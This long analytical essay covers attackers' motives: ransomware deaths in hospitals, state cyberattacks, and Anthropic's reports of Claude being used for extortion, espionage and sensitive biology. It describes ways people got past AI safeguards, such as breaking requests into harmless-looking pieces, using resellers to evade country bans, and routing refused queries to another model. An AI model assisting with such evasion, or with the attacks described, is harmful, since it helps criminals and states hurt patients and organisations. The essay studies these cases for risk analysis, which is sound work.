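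Individual deaths are difficult to attribute to such attacks. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, describes a baby in Alabama who was born during a 2019 attack with the umbilical cord around her neck and died nine months later. Monitors at the nurses' station were down, and the doctor wrote that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the heartbeat readings. The hospital denied responsibility and settled. In Germany, a woman died in 2020 after an attack forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors concluded they could not prove the delay had killed her.

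A statistical comparison avoids this problem. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It examines whether patients who were already in hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there. Because these patients were admitted before the attack, it could not have affected their choice of hospital or the hospital's decision to admit them.

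A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because people who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home. The economists therefore subtracted the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

- A₁ is the death rate among patients in the attacked hospitals when the attack began.
- A₀ is the death rate among patients there whose stays ended in the five weeks before.
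- U₁ and U₀ are the same two rates at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state.

Neprash and colleagues also adjusted for age, existing illnesses and the kind of treatment each patient needed. In the published appendix, they report an increase of 1.27 percentage points on an average death rate of 3.74%, a relative rise of 34%. When they used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points on 3.64%, or 38%.

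The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the increase is 1.15 points and the interval just includes zero, although the other comparison still gives a statistically significant result. The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the people who died may already have been close to death. However, the effect was larger in the attacks that visibly disrupted care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the deaths.

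An earlier version of the research estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38 mortality increase*, an article by Paubox, which sells secure e-mail to health providers. The economists don't appear to have updated the count since, though the published mortality effects are larger. The count leaves out younger patients and the many older Americans with private Medicare plans. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital is still very unlikely. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks on rural and safety-net hospitals* (McDill, 2026) reports that she received $2.4m in July 2026 to study the long-term effects on rural hospitals and those that serve poor patients.

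Even the low end of the range is higher than the combined death toll of Aum's sarin attacks and the anthrax letters. So criminals who wanted money and had no particular wish to hurt anyone probably killed more people than Aum, a cult that wanted an apocalypse.

### The London blood tests

The best-documented British case began on 3 June 2024, when the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. Staff could process blood tests only much more slowly than normal. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, and The Independent reported more than 1,000 postponed operations and more than 1,000 delays to cancer treatment. Hospitals that could not quickly match patients' blood types used more type O blood, which is safe for most people, so the health service appealed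 to donors across England for more.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. A year later, the hospital trust said a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. The trust did not claim that the patient would otherwise have lived. The trusts have been reviewing harm to other patients, but no total seems to be public.

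In June 2026, two years after the attack, Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reported that more hospital trusts were learning that Qilin had stolen their patients' records, including those of nearly 30,000 people in Bedfordshire. The gang had published over 400 gigabytes of data. In 2024 it told journalists that the attack was a political protest and that it was sorry for the people who suffered, but it had also demanded a ransom, so the protest was probably an excuse.

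### Why the patients do not count

Patient deaths are an externality of ransomware. A gang considers the danger to patients only to the extent that it makes managers pay sooner or police investigate harder.

Gangs would lose money on attacks on hospitals if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. The 42 to 67 deaths in the working paper came from 74 attacks, or 0.6 to 0.9 deaths per attack. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13m when they assess safety rules. At that value, the deaths from an average attack cost $7m to $12m, roughly two to four times the $3m that Hive demanded in Indiana. McGlave and colleagues estimate that the hospital also loses about $1.5m in revenue.

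Attacks on hospitals also strain neighbouring ones. A researcher explained in WAMC's *A cyberattack on one hospital can disrupt an entire network of medical providers* (2023) that after an attack on a hospital system in San Diego, a nearby hospital received over 600 extra emergency arrivals in four weeks and more than twice as many stroke patients. The Medicare study found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across the United States, so they seem to have coped with most of the strain.

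ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, an article by a security company, expects that research linking ransomware to patient deaths will not change how gangs behave. ALPHV's change of rules supports this. A profit motive limits harm only where the harm also costs the offender money or increases the risk of being caught.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 looked like ransomware and did far more damage than any gang had done. Both broke into Windows computers using a method stolen from the US National Security Agency and published, and they spread from machine to machine without anyone opening a file.

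| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2017 | June 2017 |
| Western governments blame | North Korea | Russian military intelligence |
| Likely target | Nobody in particular | Ukraine and companies doing business there |
| Reach | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | More than 60 countries |
| Estimated damage | $4bn to $8bn | About $10bn |
| Ransom collected | About $140,000 | About $10,000 |

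The hackers behind NotPetya demanded $300 per computer but had no working way to restore the files, so the demand was a disguise. They had planted the malware in an update to accounting software that most Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It wiped computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, which fits the strategic motive of weakening a country that Russia was already fighting. It then spread through company networks to the Danish shipping line Maersk, the American drug company Merck and a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania. It also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. In 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but Russia denies responsibility.

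WannaCry is harder to explain. North Korea, which also denies involvement in the attack, steals on a large scale. Its hackers took $81m from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the FBI blames them for the theft of about $1.5bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. WannaCry, a worm that infected every vulnerable computer it could find, might have been another attempt to raise money. But its operators could not easily tell which victims had paid, and word soon spread that paying was useless. Some analysts think the worm escaped before it was finished. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, though researchers at Imperial College London found no significant rise in deaths.

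WannaCry caused at least $28,000 of damage for every dollar it collected. If it was meant to make money, it shows that someone seeking profit can cause harm far greater than their gain, by overestimating the profit or losing control of the tool. The no-profit argument depends on criminals being able to tell in advance what will make money.

North Korea's government also mixes profit and strategic motives. It directs thefts for money, and United Nations investigators say that the proceeds help pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. Aum's businesses similarly supported its weapons work. Better tools for extortion or theft could therefore indirectly help a group that wants to build weapons, even if the weapons themselves would earn nothing. The next section describes cases of extortion and espionage that Anthropic says were carried out with its Claude models.

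### Where the analogy with biology holds

For a strategic actor, the most important similarity between computer worms and germs is that both can spread well past their target and back to their owner's country. The attackers behind NotPetya chose their starting point carefully, but the worm still hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Russia presumably either knew this could happen and went ahead, or failed to foresee it. Neither possibility supports Rees and Pinker's confidence that governments are cautious.

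Early virus writing also suggests how people behave when a skill becomes easy to learn. Most programmers never wrote a virus, but a few did, for reasons that would have seemed trivial to anyone estimating the threat from known criminals and terrorists. Several misjudged what their programs would do. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm that he said was meant to measure the size of the internet, but a mistake in how often it copied itself brought thousands of machines to a halt. Rees uses the term "bioerror" for the equivalent mistake with a pathogen.

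Software can be aimed far more precisely than a disease. Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected something like 100,000 computers but damaged only machinery set up like Iran's uranium centrifuges. Software can also be switched off. On the day WannaCry appeared, a young British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that it tried to contact a web address that did not exist. He registered the address for about $10, and most copies of the worm stopped spreading. (He had written software for stealing bank passwords as a teenager and later pleaded guilty to it, so he is also an example of a talented hacker who moved from crime to legal work.)

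Software can be patched faster than people can be vaccinated. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, and could distribute it to millions more computers at almost no cost. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop and authorise, which was exceptionally fast, and people then had to manufacture and inject billions of doses. Computer systems can also be restored from backups, which have no biological equivalent. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days, starting from one copy of its directory that had survived in Ghana because of a power cut.

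All of these differences make a pathogen more dangerous than a worm after release, so the world's recovery from every computer attack so far is no reason to expect an easy recovery from an engineered pandemic.

Other differences make a release less likely. Unlike a computer virus, a pandemic pathogen could kill the person who releases it, along with his family and friends. De Guzman could remove the geographical limit on his worm out of curiosity because the worst he could expect was trouble with the police. Most people who would risk damaging other people's files would not risk infecting themselves, which probably rules out nearly all of the motives that produced CIH and ILOVEYOU. The risk of infection would not deter people who want to die or who believe, as Aum's members did, that they will be spared.

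Software is also much easier to practise with. A hacker can test a program on his own computer hundreds of times in an afternoon and see at once whether it works. Aum spent three years on biological agents and learned very little from its failures. Computer crime became common partly because beginners could learn cheaply, while laboratory biology is still slow and expensive to learn. The history of hacking becomes more relevant the more AI models and automated laboratories shorten this process.

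For decades, a large number of people have known how to break into networks, yet there is no confirmed case of a hacker killing many people on purpose. This fits Pinker's view that the wish to kill many people is rare, but it is limited evidence, because hacking is a poor way to kill and anyone with that aim could do it more easily with a gun or a vehicle. In the closest known attempt, in 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to interfere with the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The US government has linked the malware to a Russian state research institute, so these attackers were probably salaried too.

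## Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude, 2025 and 2026

Companies that run AI models can read at least some of what their users type, so they sometimes learn how people want to misuse a new ability before anyone is hurt. The fullest public account of such misuse comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its longest report so far, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives one example from each of the report's seven areas, with the motive that the description suggests.

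| Area | Example | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stealing companies' data and demanding payment | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Profit |
| Influence operations | Propaganda posing as independent news | Iranian state propaganda institutions | Strategic |
| Surveillance | A phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service | A consultant | Profit for the consultant, strategic for the customer |
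| Scams | More than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were AI personas | A Chinese app studio | Profit |
| Conventional weapons | Guidance software for a rocket | A group in northern Yemen | Strategic |
| Biology | Research on viruses and toxins | Working scientists | Unclear |
| Copying Claude | Training rival models on Claude's answers | Seven Chinese AI developers | Profit |

None of the published cases involves anyone known to want to kill everyone. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users don't announce, "I want to build a biological weapon to kill everybody." We would expect to see no such cases if the no-profit argument were right, but also if such people existed and kept their plans to themselves.

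### Extortion by one criminal with an AI agent

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin from each victim. Claude analysed the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The DarkSide gang also claimed to study its victims' financial accounts, but it had developers and affiliates to share the work. Anthropic did not say how much the victims paid, if anything.

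The crime model may explain why an AI agent matters to somebody like this. Extortion pays if the ransom B is greater than (qF + C) / p. With the invented ransomware figures in the first section, the smallest ransom worth pursuing is $0.5m. Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $50,000 to $5,000 and lets one person attack 17 victims. The longer campaign attracts more attention, so the chance of punishment rises from 5% to 20%, and the punishment doubles. The expected punishment is then $0.8m for the campaign, or about $47,000 per victim. The smallest ransom worth pursuing falls to roughly $170,000, which makes a reasonable target of a clinic or church that criminals would once have ignored.

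This is how we would expect criminals to use new abilities if the no-profit argument is right. It is only partly reassuring, because attacks on hospitals probably kill patients, and easier extortion will presumably lead to more such attacks.

The criminals in the September 2026 report worked on a larger scale. One broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another extorted companies and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them for reporting security flaws. A Russian-speaking criminal who had sought between $1.5m and $2.5m for one victim's data later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A profit motive can evidently make people want the most capable models, even if they have no interest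 in the most destructive uses.

### Espionage for governments

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people who abuse AI. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. China says it opposes hacking. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

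A spy's motive is strategic, and it gives him reasons to avoid conspicuous harm, because he wants his targets to keep working and writing e-mails without noticing him. Some of the chemical manufacturers may have had secrets of military value, but the campaign, as Anthropic described it, was an attempt to collect information.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and political activists working in much the same way as GTG-1002. It had also disrupted a group whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state hackers. The group focused on the Ukrainian government and on companies that make drones or drone parts.

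Several of the people in these cases seem to have been working for pay or to further their careers. At least two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Changsha were undergraduates, and one of them was applying for a job in offensive hacking. A small team that built software for Russian drone swarms mostly did ordinary freelance work. Anthropic judged that the team was not a state body, although its members claimed to have state funding. The monitoring system that the consultant designed for Mali would cover about 25 million SIM cards. As in the Soviet weapons programme, people can work for a wage on projects that a government wants for strategic reasons.

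### The five biological cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries in the five biological cases because identifying them could endanger them. It calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In all five cases, the scientists or the people who got them access had got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

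| Research | What linked it to a state | What Claude did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain | The work was to take place at a military research institute | A filter blocked the grant application; Claude later helped to edit research material |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Nothing specific; the researcher seemed to belong to a genuine institution | Gave limited help with planning, data and writing |
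| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A state-supported research programme | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesign of various toxins | A national research programme | Helped with the research and with quarterly progress reports |

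Most of this work had little to do with pandemics. Chikungunya can cause large epidemics, but only where the mosquitoes that spread it live, and toxins do not spread. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, although Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen one.

The bird flu research is more worrying. Related viruses have killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet pass easily from person to person. Anthropic concluded that the project involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus. But the project was at a very early stage. Anthropic's filters also kept the researcher from using its better models, and the company describes the help from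 the older ones as mainly clerical. It reports no military connection in this case.

The clearest motive in these cases is the ordinary one of keeping a laboratory funded. Two of the five scientists wanted help with grant applications, and a third wanted help with progress reports to a national programme. A scientist would have this motive whether the work led to a vaccine, a weapon or nothing, so it does not indicate which of these the state intended.

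### How strong the evidence of a weapons programme is

Anthropic had reasons for suspicion besides the military institute. The scientist who redesigned toxins asked Claude to describe them vaguely in the progress reports. In the venom case, international assessments had already raised concerns about the country's work on that class of toxin. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that hid its purpose from most of its own staff. If a modern programme did the same, its scientists could be working on weapons without knowing it, and even honest answers from them might not reveal the programme's purpose.

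The comparison can make any innocent project look suspicious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. All the pathogens in question already cause disease somewhere in the world, he said, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also pays for research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops.

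The false identities and hidden locations are weaker evidence than they seem. Koblentz said they could reflect a wish to keep the research secret, which may be a sign of a weapons programme, but could also come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their work. Everyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic offers no service has got round the ban, including students and programmers, so we can infer almost nothing about a virologist's motives from it. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way because they were not meant for Anthropic, but the scientist may have wanted to protect unpublished results from competitors.

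Anthropic's own search suggests that innocent explanations are usually right. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Anthropic has not said how many were in the second group.

Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders cannot check most of these without the names. Anthropic could not settle the question even with the names. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Klein told Volz about the chikungunya project.

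None of the five cases is clearly misuse in the usual sense of deliberate harm. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, treating work that could support a weapon as potential misuse even when it cannot establish the purpose. It banned at least two of the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

Some journalists claimed more than Anthropic had. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers used the company's models to develop biological weapons. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, called all five cases "malicious activity". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in Anthropic's original text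 that remark is about laboratory tests of AI models, not the scientists.

### Resellers and their customers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among other countries. Resellers get access under false identities and sell it to the many people there who want it. The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The orthopoxvirus application came through another reseller, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

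Nothing in Anthropic's reports suggests that these middlemen wanted anyone to fall ill. The people who ran the virologists' platform treated Claude's refusals as a customer service problem. Academic researchers disliked being blocked, so the developers routed the sensitive requests to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it had answered.

A hypothetical reseller has 1,000 customers who each pay $30 a month, or $360,000 a year in total. One of them is working on a weapon. Turning that customer away would cost only $360 a year, but finding him might mean checking all 1,000 at perhaps $50 each. That would cost the reseller $50,000 and probably drive away some honest customers who dislike questions. If an outbreak followed, nearly all the harm would fall on other people, which is the same externality as in the Reedley laboratory case.

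Punishment does little to change the incentives. Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, but the operator was back in business within days.

DarkSide's developers took a share of each ransom, so they had a stake in what their affiliates did. A reseller earns the same fee whether the customer is a student doing homework or someone working on a weapon, so it can help a dangerous customer without noticing. The no-profit argument leaves out such businesses because it is only about whether the person who makes a pathogen would profit, and a business that supplied that person may have profited already.

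Some resellers also make money by keeping copies of their customers' conversations with Claude and selling them to AI developers, who use them to train their own models. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies were involved with resellers or vendors of this kind: SenseTime trained on conversations bought from outside vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. If the conversations are valuable, resellers can charge all their customers less for access, including any who want to build a weapon.

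A few resellers cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude, provided a different model, and stole customers' login details. A careful weapons programme would have good reason to avoid suppliers who might copy, sell or steal its secrets. The virologists still used resellers, which is at least as consistent with scientists wanting a useful tool as with a state guarding a secret.

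The ban on certain countries also helps create this market. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European scientists get. Honest scientists in these countries must use the same hidden channels as dishonest ones, so Anthropic has more trouble telling them apart. The company now argues that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Scientists from barred countries will still have a reason to pay a reseller unless such a scheme admits them too.

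### What other companies report

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. It grouped them under scams, hacking, covert influence operations and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. It found that the users were mostly adding AI to methods they already had. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as to run them. Its February 2026 report again dealt mostly with scams and influence operations, including one by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement.

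Google's threat report of February 2026 described state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who used its Gemini models to research targets, write phishing messages and improve their software. It also covered attempts to copy Gemini by collecting its answers. Copying a model this way, whether Gemini or Claude, mainly harms the company that made it, though Anthropic argues that copies of Claude will lack its safeguards.

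The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by about a hundred experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead divides malicious use into criminal content and activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. These are categories of possible harm, and the evidence for them includes laboratory tests and forecasts as well as real cases. The report could therefore include biological and chemical risks whether or not any company had caught someone misusing AI in that way.

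Where their reports overlap, the three companies describe similar motives. Most of the users they describe wanted money or worked for a government, and used AI for existing kinds of crime and espionage. The reports differ mainly on biology. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its services to develop biological weapons. OpenAI and Google may have seen no such cases, looked less hard, or kept their findings private. Outsiders can't tell which, because reporting is voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He added that no US government policy requires companies to assess their most advanced models for biological risks to national security.

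### What the cases cannot show about numbers

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity for these reports rather than typical misuse, so the number of cases with a given motive doesn't show how common that motive is among misusers. Routine fraud would not qualify, so profit is probably an even more common motive than the reports suggest. Five cases involve biology, partly because the subject is new and alarming.

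Anthropic's biological filter let most of the venom and toxin work through, because the company had designed it to stop beginners from getting help with known weapons. In a surveillance case, Claude refused most requests that were obviously malicious but did worse when the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a capable user would make the work look like ordinary science. If so, the company is least likely to detect the capable users who pose the greatest risk.

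That weakens any conclusion from the lack of omnicidal users in the reports. Suppose ten people with a serious plan for mass killing used Claude last year, and Anthropic had a 5% chance of recognising each one. The chance that it recognised none of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With 1,000 such people, it would be practically zero. So if Anthropic would have published such a case, the absence of one is decent evidence that large numbers of would-be mass killers weren't using Claude, but it does little to rule out a handful.

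This fits what David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer: "most people don't want to do terrorism". But Bostrom's apocalyptic residual could be just a handful of people. The people known to have consulted chatbots before an attack, described in the next section, are also few.

People who use only other models do not appear in Anthropic's reports. Mali's monitoring system runs on AI models inside the country, so banning the consultant's account stopped his work with Claude but did not affect the system. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also ran a separate model on an internal network. Someone with a secret to protect might never send it to an American company, so Anthropic's users may be less careful or less committed than the people it most wants to find.

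### Doubts about a company's evidence

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify while the media repeated them. Security researchers had raised a similar objection to the report on GTG-1002, because Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would have let other companies look for the same hackers in their own systems.

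The complaint is now weaker for the hacking cases, because Anthropic published such traces for several of them in September 2026. Microsoft had also described one of the suspected Russian group's methods two months earlier. The public has only Anthropic's account of the biological cases, although the company gave copies of its report to a few outside experts before publication and shared findings with government authorities.

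People have a further reason to be suspicious because Anthropic has been preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and frightening stories about a product can make it seem powerful. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether recent warnings from people in AI were a ploy to raise a company's valuation or to distract from less popular issues. She didn't know, but guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

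Anthropic has a commercial motive, but it does not explain the content of the biological cases very well. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer that virologists linked to a military institute had regained access within days of a ban, or to describe Claude's help with bird flu as clerical. Anthropic states that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse. Its commercial interests are easier to see in its proposed remedy of checking customers' identities, which would also make it harder for competitors to copy its models.

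Some scientists think Anthropic made routine research sound sinister. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued in comments to the journal Science that many of the experiments, and perhaps all, were basic biology, according to Dnews' Greek article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature, and may do so to understand how a virus spreads or how to treat it.

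Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, made a different objection. He thinks chatbots such as Claude have so far had a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times analysis. He is more concerned about future models built specifically for biology. He also welcomed Anthropic's efforts to watch for dangerous intent, provided its account is accurate.

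Inglesby told the same newspaper that chatbots can offer more than a search engine because they will answer any number of follow-up questions and help solve problems. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Jason Kaelber, who works on AI and on how viruses move between species, argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once took an expert. He thinks it cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies that a laboratory needs.

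Endy may well be right about the effect so far, and Anthropic's own assessment of the bird flu case supports him. But his point is about uplift, and the five cases are most useful as evidence of demand. Virologists with real laboratories wanted Claude badly enough to pay middlemen for it, and they will presumably want its successors more.

The strongest reply to the sceptics came from Andrew Weber, who handled nuclear, chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama and read Anthropic's report before its release. He told Volz the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He wants companies to limit such models to trusted researchers and keep them from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, where he says weapons work continues. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention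 who also read the report in advance, said AI could let people with bad intentions "hide in plain sight".

Weber's description goes well beyond what Anthropic published. The company describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that any of them were developing weapons. His claim about China is also firmer than the State Department's finding. Koblentz's caution is easier to defend on the published evidence, though Weber may have had better grounds than his readers do if he saw the names that Anthropic withheld.

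The governments that received Anthropic's findings are better placed to settle the matter, since they can compare the findings with their own intelligence. But a government that identified a weapons programme this way might keep quiet about it so that the scientists would go on using Claude.

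## Lone attackers who consulted chatbots

Anthropic has published no case of a Claude user who openly planned mass murder, but several people who wanted to kill have asked a chatbot questions first. They became known because they carried out an attack, police investigated them or, in one case, an AI company reported its own user. The table covers four of them.

| Place and date | Motive | Weapon | What the chatbot contributed | Legal outcome |
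|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | A "wake-up call" to the country, and distress about his time at war, according to his notes | Vehicle filled with fireworks and fuel | Answers about explosives, which OpenAI said were already public | None; he killed himself |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Belief that life should not be created or continued | Car bomb | Research on explosives about four months earlier, according to prosecutors | The bomber died; his alleged supplier died in custody before trial |
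| Gujarat, November 2025 | Support for Islamic State (alleged) | Ricin, a plant poison (alleged) | Information about ricin (alleged); unclear whether it helped | Three arrests; no verdict seems to have been reported |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil, June 2026 | Resentment over child support, and a wish to die (alleged) | Apparently undecided | Unknown; police have his questions but not the answers | 54 days in custody, then release without charge |

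"Lone" applies only loosely to some of these people. The Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a supplier, and police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men.

### Las Vegas and Gujarat

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the fireworks and fuel in the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. In notes on his phone, he called the explosion a wake-up call rather than terrorism, and wrote that he needed to clear his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. The FBI said he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder.

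The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said this was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings about harmful or illegal activities.

A federal explosives official said the device was cruder than he would have expected from someone with Livelsberger's military experience. Livelsberger apparently did much less damage than his skills allowed, as a spectacle was enough for his purpose. Researchers who study capability tend to assume that attackers will do as much damage as they can.

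The Gujarat case is the only one of the four whose main suspect had scientific training. In November 2025 the state's anti-terrorism police arrested a doctor and two other men, and accused the doctor of preparing ricin for a contact in Islamic State's Afghan branch. According to Digi24, investigators believe the suspects used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about producing ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped. If the police are right, the motive was probably strategic, like that of the earlier jihadists who tried to make ricin. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful plot could not have started a pandemic.

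### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and put four bystanders in hospital. *Palm Springs Explosion* (Donahue and B., 2025) describes his alleged views as "anti-natalist" and "pro-mortalist". Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children, and pro-mortalists also think that people who already exist would be better off dead. In a recording he left, Bartkus complained that nobody had asked for his consent before bringing him into the world.

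Bilal Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, told reporters that an "anti-pro-life ideology" was why the clinic became the target, according to the Long Beach Post. He was referring to Bartkus and Daniel Jongyon Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state. In *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors had charged Park with shipping and paying for large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. Park died in a Los Angeles jail on 24 June 2025, three weeks after his arrest, so no court tested the allegations.

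The evidence for AI's role comes from a single episode in the criminal complaint. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus asked about explosives in January, three days before Park came to stay with him for about two weeks. Prosecutors say the two men ran experiments in Bartkus's garage during the visit.

The chatbot probably made little difference. Park allegedly sent Bartkus 180 pounds of the chemical in January and another 90 pounds shortly before the bombing. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that Park's purchases began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The FBI also mentioned an explosive recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Bartkus therefore seems to have had a human partner with the materials, and at least one of the two men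 was interested in explosives before ChatGPT was available.

### Beliefs that favour human extinction

Very few people with views like these are violent. The best-known defender of antinatalism is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who argued in a 2006 book that coming into existence always harms a person. His main reason is an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If someone never exists, the absence of his pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of his pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Someone who does exist feels pain, and his pleasures give him no advantage over never having existed.

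Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let the species die out, but not that anyone should kill. He argues that people who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live, and that death harms them. Pro-mortalists reject this last claim, but most of them don't claim a right to decide for other people whether they live or die.

An older argument comes closer to justifying omnicide. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to the theory that our only duty is to reduce suffering, because it would require a ruler with a weapon that could kill everybody instantly and painlessly to use it. An engineered pandemic would be neither instant nor painless, and it would almost certainly leave survivors. Even someone who accepted the theory would have reason to reject a pandemic as the method, unless they thought the suffering of future generations outweighed everything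 else.

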